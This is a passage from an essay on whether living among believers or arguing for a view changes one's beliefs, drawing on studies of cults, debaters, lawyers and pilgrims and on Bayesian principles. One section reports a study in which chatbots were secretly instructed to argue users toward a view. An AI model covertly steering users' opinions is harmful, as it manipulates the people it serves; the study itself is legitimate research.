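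Warman and Efird reply that a belief isn't irrational merely because a person would have lacked it if her life had gone differently. For example, someone might know that Britain's Secret Ballot Act dates from 1872 only because she took a particular college course. They are right, but if Parliament had passed the Act in 1873, the course would almost certainly have taught her that date. By contrast, if a year of Masses would make someone a Catholic whether or not Catholicism is true, her conversion has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that Catholicism is true.

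They also point out that Garber's objection assumes that a body of evidence permits only one reasonable response, which some philosophers deny. Sally may well have been free to read her evidence either way, but holy water gave her no reason to switch from one reading to the other.

### Pruss's coin

The objection would be much weaker if the practices worked by producing evidence. In a June blog post, *Epistemic rationality and Pascal's Wager*, Pruss (2026) explains why he used to think this defense of Pascal couldn't work. Suppose a woman expects that going to Mass will raise her credence in God. If she expects Mass to give her good evidence, she should raise her credence now, because learning that there is evidence for a claim is already evidence for it. If she expects Mass to change her mind in some other way, she is planning to brainwash herself.

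Pruss now thinks the first half of this dilemma contains a mistake. He assumes that someone believes a claim when her credence in it is above some threshold, such as 0.9. Suppose she knows that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and that someone has tossed it out of her sight. Her credence that it is fair is 0.5, so she doesn't believe it. If she looks, she has a 1/4 chance of seeing tails and becoming certain that the coin is fair. Otherwise she will see heads, and her credence should fall to 1/3. Her credence stays at 0.5 on average (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2), but looking gives her a chance of reaching belief, and looking is not irrational.

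Going to Mass could work the same way. Pruss imagines someone who has a credence of 0.5 that God exists and thinks that, if he does, Mass has a 0.2 chance of obviously and radically transforming her life. Suppose the chance would be 0.01 if God didn't exist. Her credence should then rise to about 0.95 if the transformation happened and fall to about 0.45 if it didn't. She would have roughly a one in ten chance of coming to believe for a good reason.

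This is rational only if she lets her credence fall when nothing happens, which Pascal doesn't suggest. She also needs to know how often people's lives would change without God's help. If regular singing, new friends and giving up drink would transform one churchgoer in ten anyway, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and a transformation should raise her credence to about 0.67, well short of belief. Pruss, who doubts that Pascal reasoned this way, doesn't defend practices that people choose for their non-rational effect on belief.

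### Writing against one's own opinion

Davis and Mackie both assume that acting as if a claim were true can lead people to believe it. Davis calls this a psychological fact and cites research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people reduce this discomfort by changing one of the things that conflict. For example, someone who can't take back a lie she told for no good reason can come to think that it was nearly true.

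In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task and then paid some of them to tell another person that it was enjoyable. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) review such studies in *Self-Persuasion* and report that, on a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who hadn't had to recommend it. Students paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, so these students had less need to change their opinion of the task. Each comparison involved just 40 people.

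Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. In 1983 Croyle and Cooper asked students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus to write in favour of one. Those reminded that they could refuse moved further towards supporting the ban than those simply told to write. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind, but each group had only ten students.

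Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people for an improved version of this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write them. A control group suggested other university policies. Everyone then rated their agreement with raising fees on a scale from 1 to 9.

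Freedom to refuse made no difference. Students who had felt free averaged 2.60, and those who had felt less free averaged 2.66. But both groups were slightly more favourable than the control group, which averaged 2.14. The gap between the students who had felt free and the control group was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Most of the students had also given their opinion a week or more earlier. Those who freely argued for higher fees had since moved up by 1.0 point. The control group had moved up by 0.47 without arguing for higher fees, so the essay seems to account for only about half a point. The students who argued for higher fees still opposed them strongly.

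The students felt more uncomfortable and conflicted when they argued against their own opinion, as Festinger would have predicted. But among those who had felt free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues think the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Some of this could be learning, since a student who had never considered what higher fees might pay for would have found a relevant reason to support them. But she knew she had looked for arguments on only one side, and she should have allowed for that.

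### Debaters who don't choose their side

Competitive debaters regularly and skilfully argue for positions they didn't choose. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, which covered 19 motions in total. The organisers assigned sides at random, and the debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, one claim was that over 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought Europe's border-free area did their country more harm than good. More accurate answers gave the debaters a better chance of winning money.

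Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, those proposing a motion thought that claims favouring it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the debates in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Being randomly assigned a side gave debaters no evidence about what Britons had said in a survey, so the gap between the groups is clearly unwarranted belief change. The change was small, however. If each side moved equally far, as the comparison with the judges suggests, a debater proposing the motion who began at 50 per cent would have ended at about 53 or 54.

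After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters had learned new opposing arguments, but the two sides still differed by about 5 points on the facts and 8 points on which side would win. At the two tournaments where the researchers asked again the next day, about 80 per cent of the gap on factual questions remained. Increasing the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The effect on factual questions was about half as large among more experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident in their side's chances.

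The researchers also asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The side they were on had no clear effect on how they divided it before the debate, and only a slight effect afterwards. A debater may overestimate some facts that suit their side without caring much more about the cause. Overall, the effects were about a fifth of the average size in the laboratory studies the researchers reviewed. They suggest this may be because journals prefer to publish striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily persuaded.

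Part of the explanation seems to be that debaters spend their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side and then forget to correct for this. In an older experiment that supports this idea, Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate over a legal case. The students disagreed less about what was fair if they learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. When other researchers repeated the experiment, the effect was about half as large but still substantial. Someone who wants to argue for a rival worldview would therefore do well to read the evidence before preparing her speech.

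### Advocates who try to stay neutral

The debaters weren't trying to keep their assigned side from influencing them. Lawyers are supposed to try, because a client needs both a committed advocate and an honest estimate of her chances. In this way, lawyers are like an anthropologist who sings at a revival meeting while trying to set aside the question of whether God exists.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether law students could argue one side of a case without becoming biased towards it. His 391 students acted out a Supreme Court hearing in an insider-trading case, and each was randomly assigned to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or a judge. Most had no more than half an hour to read a short summary of the case, and then argued for ten minutes. Afterwards, more than half of those who had represented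 the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had represented the defendant. The judges' predictions fell in between.

This effect looks much bigger than the debaters', but the figures aren't comparable. Spamann's students had to predict a winner, and a student who thinks a case is close can switch predictions after a very small change in credence. His study is more informative about whether people can correct themselves. He reminded a random half of the students in two of his classes that they had been advocates and that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect.

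In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) reached a similar conclusion from ten experiments with 3,104 people. In the first, participants read about Harrison, a company finance chief on trial for embezzlement. The researchers told some outright that he was innocent and others that he was guilty, then assigned each participant to prosecute or defend him in a simple game. Defenders had to press the space bar to remove the word "GUILTY" from under his photograph, and prosecutors had to remove the word "INNOCENT". The fastest players could win $10.

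Nothing in the game was evidence about Harrison's character, and participants already knew whether he had stolen the money. Yet Melnikoff and Strohminger found across their experiments that merely giving people an incentive to advocate changed their beliefs about a person's character, his guilt and the punishment he deserved. This happened even when participants could earn money for accurate beliefs, and even to professional lawyers. In one experiment, the researchers warned participants that their role might bias them and told them they had to judge Harrison fairly to succeed. Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that people can't control the effect.

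That conclusion is too strong if it means that nothing helps. Spamann describes a study in which Babcock and colleagues eliminated a similar bias by having people write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Telling oneself to be neutral seems to do much less than doing some work on behalf of the other side. Merely resolving to bracket may therefore offer little protection, but Harding's habit of explaining each experience to herself in secular terms may have protected her better.

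### From an afternoon to several years

Praying every day for a year is very different from writing an essay for five minutes. In the experiment closest to Pascal's advice, Luhrmann, Howard Nusbaum and Ronald Thisted randomly assigned Christians to spend half an hour a day for about a month on one of several activities. Some imagined scenes from the Bible in detail and talked with God in them, while others listened to lectures on the Gospels. The imaginative prayer group reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences than the lecture group.

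This is good evidence that practice can change what people experience, and it fits with what happened to Luhrmann among the magicians. But the participants already believed in God, so the experiment couldn't show whether prayer leads nonbelievers to believe.

It is hard to say whether the small effects of role-play would add up over years. A debater whose credence rises from 50 to 53.5 per cent has multiplied her odds by about 1.15. If an atheist with a credence of 0.05 in God multiplied her odds by that much every week, and none of the effect wore off, she would reach about 0.5 in five months. Debaters avoid this because they may be assigned the other side next time, whereas someone immersed in a worldview always argues for the same one.

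The limited evidence suggests that the effects don't build up so steadily. One of Spamann's classes learned their roles five days before the hearing, and their predictions were no more biased than those of students who had half an hour or less. He also cites a study by Eigen and Listokin of students who had typically prepared for over 30 hours across several weeks. They also favoured their own side, but he doesn't report that the extra time made them far more biased. Neither comparison is decisive, since Spamann didn't assign the preparation time at random and gave the five-day class longer materials.

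Most of these experiments also concern questions on which people have weak opinions or little information. A student who has never heard of an insider-trading case has no prior opinion about it, while someone who rejects a religion or a political movement may have thought about it for decades. The students who wrote in favour of higher fees are a better comparison because they cared about the subject, and their opinions barely changed. Shukman's unchanged politics after a year undercover are at least consistent with this.

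A direct test of Pascal's advice would randomly assign unbelievers to attend Mass or do some other weekly activity for a year. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether acting like a Catholic had changed anyone's mind, because those attending Mass would also spend every Sunday with Catholics. Role-play experiments leave out this part of Pascal's advice, spending time with believers, almost completely. The students wrote their essays in separate cubicles, Spamann's advocates argued against a classmate, and none of them had to live with people who believed what they had argued.

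## How far living among believers changes people

In the 1970s, some parents in Britain and the United States concluded that the Unification Church had brainwashed their grown-up children, who had moved in with its members and ended up selling flowers in the street for the church. Sun Myung Moon had founded the religion in Seoul in 1954, and his followers, known to outsiders as Moonies, believed that he was the Messiah. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their children and lock them up until they gave up their new beliefs. Many other people also believed that cults brainwashed their recruits. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* reports a survey of 1,000 New York residents, 43 per cent of whom agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone leave an organised religion for a cult.

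The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church by living with its members for days or weeks at a time, which nobody could safely do if the theory were right. She also counted how many of their guests joined.

### How many guests joined

Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, describes tracking over 1,000 people who had signed up for residential workshops in and around London in 1979. Ninety per cent did not become members, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the subject, reported that four per cent of those who had volunteered for a two-day workshop were full-time members two years later.

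So out of every 1,000 people who agreed to attend, about 100 joined and about 40 were full-time members two years later. The church's success rate with people its members stopped in the street must have been lower still, since many of them never agreed to attend. Barker also gave out questionnaires, and Field, who catalogued them, lists a sample of 1,621 applicants to the workshops and another of 217 people who attended. These figures don't mean that only 217 of the 1,621 applicants turned up.

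The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 workshop guests at about the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. Seventy-four left after the opening weekend, and nine eventually joined.

Outsiders easily overestimated how many people remained Moonies because they noticed people joining but not leaving. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chairman of an anti-cult group objected that he knew of hundreds who had joined. She pointed out that both claims could be true if most recruits soon left.

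Her figures refute the idea that the workshops were irresistible, but they don't show that the workshops had little effect. Hardly any of those 1,000 people would have gone to work full time for Moon if they had spent the weekend at home, so 40 is a lot for a two-day event. But people who accept an invitation to a religious workshop are probably more open to religion than most, so someone who went only to study the church might be less likely to join.

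### Friends before doctrine

In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched one of the church's first American groups win converts. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, calls their 1965 article "Becoming a World-Saver" the most influential sociological theory of conversion. On their account, a future convert suffers from acute tension, looks to religion for a solution and meets the group at a turning point in her life. She makes friends in the group, and these friendships come to outweigh her ties to family and friends outside it. Finally, constant contact with members makes her an active one.

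In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Stark explained why he came to consider friendship so important. Young Oon Kim, the missionary who brought the church to Oregon, won nobody over with her public talks. Her first converts were a housewife she lodged with and two of the woman's neighbours. Some of their husbands joined next, then some of the husbands' workmates. The converts later said that Moon's teaching had drawn them in, but Lofland and Stark remembered when most of them had found their new friends' beliefs rather odd.

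Converts' memories are also poor evidence because conversion can change how people remember their pasts. In 1983 David Snow and Richard Machalek reported that converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist sect, had forgotten some events and reinterpreted others to fit their new beliefs. Someone whose new religion teaches that unbelievers are lost will probably remember having been lost. McKinnon adds that every story needs a problem to set it going, and that a story ending in conversion needs a problem that conversion could solve. Lofland and Stark may therefore have mistaken the usual shape of a story for the causes of conversion. Former members have the same difficulty, because they retell the story from the point of view of someone who got out.

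This criticism most weakens the early steps in the theory, the tension and the search for religious answers. It applies less to friendship, because an observer can see who spends time with whom before anyone converts. Galanter also found that guests who stayed for most of the workshops and then left had closer ties to people outside the church than those who joined did, although the two groups had similar feelings about the church's members and doctrine.

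But friends weren't the only attraction. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, thinks outsiders have often overlooked the religious teaching, which drew in a considerable number of young people and may have mattered to most of them. A recruit could well have come because of a friend and stayed because the doctrine seemed to make sense of history. Friends are a particular problem for someone who wants to understand a worldview without adopting it, because even if she refuses to recite a creed, she can't learn much from people she keeps at a distance.

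### A weekend at Camp K

Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, describes how those friendships can affect someone in two and a half days. Galanti, an anthropologist researching deprogramming, went to Camp K, a Unification camp in northern California, posing as a young woman who had wandered in by chance. She expected the staff to keep her hungry and short of sleep, but they let her sleep until nine and fed her five times a day.

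Galanti found the lectures boring and the doctrine ridiculous, and she noticed each technique as the members used it on her. When a woman called Jane praised her for being so open, she recognised "love bombing", the practice of showering newcomers with attention, but she also thought Jane was right. The members got her to make up a dance in five minutes, and at least a dozen of them told her how great it was. When everyone had to name the best part of the day, she wanted to say volleyball. She thought this would sound shallow next to the others' answers about the lectures, so she said she had enjoyed meeting so many nice people.

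By Sunday she had grown fond of Jane and another member and felt guilty about deceiving them. When a friend who had once been a Moonie picked her up, she told him she'd had a great time and said, "Remind me again what's so bad about the Moonies." The next day she asked a former deprogrammer how deprogramming worked, and the woman said it was exactly what the two of them had been doing.

Barker's method would have counted Galanti among those who resisted, and Galanti's opinion of Moon's theology hadn't changed. But she had stopped caring about things she knew before she arrived, such as the members' long hours of fund-raising and their leaders' wealth. She had let the kindness of the people she met affect her judgement of the whole organisation, when it was evidence about the members and had little bearing on what the leaders do with the money. She recovered within days, with help from two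 people who had worked as deprogrammers and can't have been neutral about the church.

A longer visit would have given the members time to teach her their way of interpreting events. Barker also did research at Camp K, where members asked guests about their dreams before breakfast each day and told them what the dreams really meant.

### Whom the members trust

New friends have more influence when a person stops listening to anyone else. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways this happens. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps only because all their friends read the same newspaper. People in an echo chamber may hear it constantly, but they have learned to distrust anyone who argues for it. Supplying the missing information will often burst a bubble. In an echo chamber, the same information can strengthen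 members' trust in their leaders, who predicted that outsiders would say such things.

The Moonies at Camp K joked about brainwashing all weekend. They told Galanti that people had become too cynical to believe anyone could be so happy, and so assumed the church had tampered with its members' minds. If a recruit then phoned her parents and they said she had been "brainwashed", her new friends' prediction would have come true. But her parents would probably have said this whether or not Moon was the Messiah, so the correct prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that he was. Members also regarded outsiders as satanic, and several times during her research Barker heard the warning "Satan invades", which meant that evil spirits might attack her.

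Kidnapping recruits made this worse. According to Barker, many went back to the church more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. The church's opponents could be just as hard to inform. When she offered her findings to FAIR, the British anti-cult group whose chairman had disputed her figures, it accused her of being a Moonie or a dupe.

Nguyen thinks people get out of echo chambers when they come to trust someone outside. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a rising star of American white nationalism. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Friday-night dinners, and Black renounced the movement about two years later. The process started with company and good food, as it did at Camp K. But knowing Stevenson also gave Black evidence against what the movement taught about Jews, and it made Black willing to examine evidence that had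 been available all along. So a friendship can help someone learn. Black's new friends didn't require anyone to stop listening to white nationalists, whereas Moon's followers saw people outside their church as satanic.

### What it costs to leave

In *Autobiography of a Former Moonie*, Scharff, a former member of the Unification Church, describes the church's method as "luring and locking". The luring could take weeks. The New York Review of Books retells the story of Chris, a recruit who was lonely at college, stayed an extra week at a farm in Boonville and then pledged to stay three more. Nobody had told him that the farm belonged to the church.

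Community capture means coming to hold a group's beliefs because one's friends, work and standing depend on the group. The more a member depends on the group, the harder it is to leave. Moon chose husbands and wives for his followers, so a member who lost her faith might also lose her marriage, her home and her work. She might stay and hide her disbelief, as Everett did for years before he told his family. But she has a strong motive to find the doctrine convincing, since she would then have no reason to leave.

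Charles Laughead, an American doctor, described this motive in 1954. He and his wife followed Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Laughead had lost his job at a university health centre for promoting the prophecy. When the saucers didn't come, he told another member that he had given up just about everything and cut every bridge, and said, "I can't afford to doubt." He was citing his sacrifices as a reason to keep believing, though they weren't evidence that the aliens existed.

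### Observers among the believers

Laughead was talking to Henry Riecken, a psychologist who was only pretending to believe. Riecken, Leon Festinger and Stanley Schachter had joined Martin's group along with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that its committed members kept their faith after the flood failed to arrive and began trying much harder to win converts. This story did much to make Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance famous.

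Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined newly available research notes and found that the researchers had done much more than observe. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. One observer, Liz Williams, got into the group by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and later faked messages from aliens. Martin was impressed that strangers kept arriving with such stories and took them as independent confirmation of her prophecy. But the observers would have told her these stories whether or not a flood was coming, because they wanted to study her.

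On the night the saucer was due, Martin produced a message explaining why it had not landed. Riecken made fun of it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead responded with the speech about not being able to afford doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had vanished. Martin cheered up at once and wrote a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

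Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the events he had come to watch. Riecken certainly affected the second message and the group's morale, but Martin had already tried to explain the failure before he mocked her attempt, so she didn't need him to make her look for excuses. Kelly's evidence about what happened before and after weakens the book more. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due, and it soon broke up. By 1955 Martin was telling a magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up. Laughead's sacrifices didn't keep him loyal to the prophecy for long either, although he and Martin went on believing in aliens.

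Observers who don't pretend to believe also affect a group. Unification members knew that Barker wasn't one of them, and they discussed things with her that they could hardly discuss with anyone else, since another member might have felt bound to report a doubt to the leaders. She may have made it easier for some people to leave, or to bear staying. Anyone who enters a group to find out how firmly its members believe should allow for the effect of her own questions. If she counts believers, she should also remember that some of them may be pretending.

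### Those who stay

Kelly thinks scholars have overestimated how well religious groups survive failed prophecies, partly because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. Studies of individuals can be skewed in a similar way. Only 9 of Galanter's 104 guests joined, but counting only the 30 who stayed beyond the weekend raises the rate from about 9 per cent to 30 per cent. Those who stayed may already have been more inclined to join, so the higher rate doesn't show that staying longer made people more likely to convert.

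That may be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 guests include 100 who will join after any pleasant weekend and 900 whom nothing will persuade. If 700 of the 900 go home on Sunday, a third of the remaining 300 will join, even though the extra days changed nobody's mind. The figures would be the same if all the guests had instead been equally persuadable when they arrived and the extra days had converted a third of those who happened to stay, so we can't tell the two cases apart from counts of how many stayed and joined.

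Barker's finding that 90 per cent of guests resisted conversion is little comfort to someone who plans to stay for a year. The guests could go home as soon as they felt bored or alarmed, and a guest who left because she felt herself weakening counted as having resisted. A researcher who has promised herself to stay until she understands the group has given up that protection. But she also differs from the people who usually stay, most of whom liked what they found, so their conversion rate may exaggerate her risk.

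Children born into the church provide a partial check because they didn't choose to enter it. Barker found that a large majority of the first generation raised in it had left. Living among believers for years evidently doesn't make everyone stay, though some who left may have kept many of the beliefs.

### Experiments that decide who goes in

Researchers can avoid self-selection if chance decides who goes. Pakistan allots some places on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, by lottery, so the losers wanted to go as much as the winners did. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), the economists David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 applicants several months after the pilgrims returned. The pilgrims prayed and fasted more than the applicants who lost the lottery, and made less use of local customs such as amulets. They were also more tolerant of other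 sects, ethnic groups and religions, and more supportive of girls' schooling and women's employment.

Clingingsmith and colleagues think that mixing with Muslims from around the world did more to cause these changes than religious instruction did. Some of this looks like learning. A Pakistani man who meets devout pilgrims whose wives have jobs learns that other Muslims see no conflict between being devout and having a wife who works. Seeing people manage without amulets is weaker evidence, by comparison, that amulets don't work. The study is the best evidence available that weeks among believers can change people for months afterwards, but everyone in it was already a Muslim, so it doesn't show how many atheists would come to believe in God after the same experience.

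In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla offered 304 of 763 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a more liberal channel. After a month, these viewers knew more about stories that CNN had covered and Fox hadn't, and some of their political opinions had changed. They were also more inclined to think that Fox would not report wrongdoing by President Trump, whom it generally supported. If they had been in an echo chamber of the kind Nguyen describes, watching CNN should have had little effect or made them trust Fox more. They seem to have been in something closer to a bubble, at least on these subjects. When the payments stopped, most went back to Fox, and the changes had largely faded two months later.

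Watching television differs from living among believers, but the result suggests that the effects of living among new people last only if a person stays with them. Some of what faded was probably knowledge, so a person who returns to her old friends may lose things she had learned as well as things she had merely absorbed.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) later tested whether people's views shift when someone tries to change them gradually and in secret. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After a month, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had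 a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would win an extra 1 percentage point of the vote and the open conversation 21.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits made the subject more likely to come up were no more persuaded than the rest, but even they averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks. People also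 rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less keen to go on using it.

The comparison slightly favors open argument, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60 per cent of a chatbot's initial effect remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be several times as large as the covert effect.

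This is good evidence that a few remarks slipped into other conversations don't add up to a new outlook. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of living with believers, who bring up their beliefs all day. Camp K had three lectures a day, with songs before and after each one. The chatbot's users also didn't risk losing friends by disagreeing with it.

We also can't tell from the size of the open conversation's effect whether people learned anything. The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, and both groups moved towards the side it took. Perhaps both had been overconfident and heard some good points for the first time, or perhaps a fluent speaker can shift most people's views somewhat in any direction. Either way, anyone who had read the results beforehand could have roughly predicted how the conversation would change her mind.

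## Whether a change of mind you could have predicted can be warranted

People can often predict which way immersing themselves in a worldview will move their beliefs, much as someone who knew the chatbot results could. A student who leaves for a liberal university in a liberal city, for example, can expect to become more liberal. But if she expects to respond only to evidence, and to do so correctly, she can't expect to end up more confident on average than she is now.

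### Why the average stays put

Suppose a woman has a credence of 20 per cent in a worldview's central claim and is about to spend a month with people who believe it. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she will find good evidence and leave with a credence of 50 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance that she won't and will leave with a credence of 10 per cent. Her average credence on leaving is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10, or 20 per cent, the same as her credence now.

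To see why, suppose 1,000 people like her each investigate a different claim that deserves a credence of 20 per cent. About 200 of the claims are true. After a month, 250 people have a credence of 50 per cent and 750 have a credence of 10 per cent. If they have judged the evidence well, about 125 of the first group's claims and 75 of the second group's are true, which is still about 200 in total. The evidence helped them separate the likelier claims from the less likely ones, but it couldn't change how many were true.

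Now suppose she expects a 70 per cent chance of leaving 60 per cent confident and a 30 per cent chance of leaving 10 per cent confident. Her average expected confidence is then 45 per cent. For that to be accurate across the 1,000 people, 450 of their claims would have to be true, but only 200 are. Unless she has misjudged the chances, either she should move to 45 per cent before she goes or she expects something besides evidence to change her mind. Pruss's coin is consistent with this, because looking at it gave a chance of reaching belief without raising the average.

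Readers of the internet forum LessWrong know this rule as *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the title of a post. It applies only to the average of the confidence levels a person might end up with, so she can be fairly sure which way she will move. She might think it 90 per cent likely that her confidence in a claim will rise from 20 to 22 per cent, and 10 per cent likely that she will discover a fraud and it will drop to 2 per cent. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 20 per cent.

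### Trusting one's future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called Reflection, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. If a woman learned only that her credence in a claim would be 60 per cent next month, it should be 60 per cent now. Her present credence must then equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, however she comes by it.

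Van Fraassen argued for this with a series of bets, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out in general terms. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the group will raise her confidence in its claim to 60 per cent, but that this would be no evidence for the claim. A bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from her for 20 cents that will pay a dollar if the claim is true, with the sale to go ahead only if the group persuades her. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her for the 60 cents she now thinks it is worth, and she loses 40 cents. He also offers her a side bet, fair by her own estimate of the chances, in which she wins 12 cents if the group persuades her and loses 28 cents if it doesn't. Together, the bets cost her 28 cents whatever happens.

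Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many think that anyone who would accept one has opinions that don't fit together. But sometimes people plainly shouldn't trust their future selves. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that someone who knows she is about to take LSQ should already be 99 per cent confident that she can fly. Maher (1992) says in *Diachronic Rationality* that people also seem right to discount opinions they will form while drunk. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

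Briggs's solution is to limit Reflection to people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. Anyone who isn't certain should work out how far she expects her future confidence to overshoot and subtract that amount. In an example Briggs borrows, a magician named Persi is so eloquent that he can convince anyone that he knows how a fair coin landed. His friend is 90 per cent sure that he knows. If he tells her it landed heads, she will become certain that it did. For now, she should think he would be right 95 per cent of the time, because he would guess correctly in half of the cases where he didn't know. She expects to overshoot by 5 points, so she should treat her future certainty as 95 per cent confidence.

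On this view, someone who expects to take LSQ can lose money to the bookmaker without holding contradictory opinions. She loses because she justifiably doubts that she will think clearly later. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) likewise describes Reflection as a principle about learning or other favourable changes.

Briggs's example is very close to immersion. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors think that people can choose what to believe. She expects that she would probably come to believe in God there. She shouldn't treat that future belief as evidence if she thinks the university would ruin her standards, but she should trust it completely if she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing. If she expects some of both, or is unsure which to expect, she should give the belief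 some weight. She therefore needs an opinion of the university before she can calculate how much weight to give, but people often immerse themselves in a place because they don't yet know what to think of it.

### Good's theorem

If evidence leaves a person's credence unchanged on average, she might wonder why she should collect any. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who will use evidence rationally can never expect to do worse by looking at it than by ignoring it, provided that looking takes no money, time or effort. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

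Suppose the people the woman is visiting are survivalists, who predict that the banks will fail within a year. If she moves her savings into gold, she will gain $10,000 if they are right and lose $5,000 if they are wrong. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they are right, so she would expect to lose $2,000 by buying gold, and she leaves her money in the bank. She can now look at some free evidence which, as before, has a 25 per cent chance of raising her confidence to 50 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of lowering it to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent she would still leave her money in the bank. At 50 per cent she would buy gold and expect to gain $2,500, so a 25 per cent chance of this makes looking at the evidence worth $625 to her. She may still lose money, since the banks will survive half the time she buys gold. But the evidence changes what she does only when it gives her a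 good reason to act differently, so on average it can't hurt her.

She can also expect to get closer to the truth. There is now a 20 per cent chance that the survivalists are right, in which case she gives the truth a credence of 20 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance that they are wrong, in which case she gives it 80 per cent. That averages 68 per cent, and she can expect the average to rise to 74 per cent after she looks at the evidence. *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, another LessWrong post, discusses this kind of gain, and a commenter links it to Good's theorem.

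Good assumed that people become certain of what they learn, but visitors to a group often only half trust their impressions. Graves extends the proof to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. The other conditions are harder to meet. Living with survivalists takes a month and may end some friendships. More importantly, the woman has to respond rationally to what she finds.

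Suppose instead that she has a 70 per cent chance of leaving 60 per cent confident for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. She would then buy gold, expecting to gain $4,000. By her present estimate, the purchase would lose her $2,000 on average. So she should expect to lose $1,400 by visiting, even if the visit itself were free. Schwenkler's "Risk It" policy of trusting that the truth will win is good for the ideal reasoner in Good's proof, but the proof doesn't show that it is good for anyone whose judgement the visit might damage.

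### What being persuaded is worth

Suppose the woman comes home convinced, and her sister wants to know whether to take this as evidence. That depends on the likelihood ratio.

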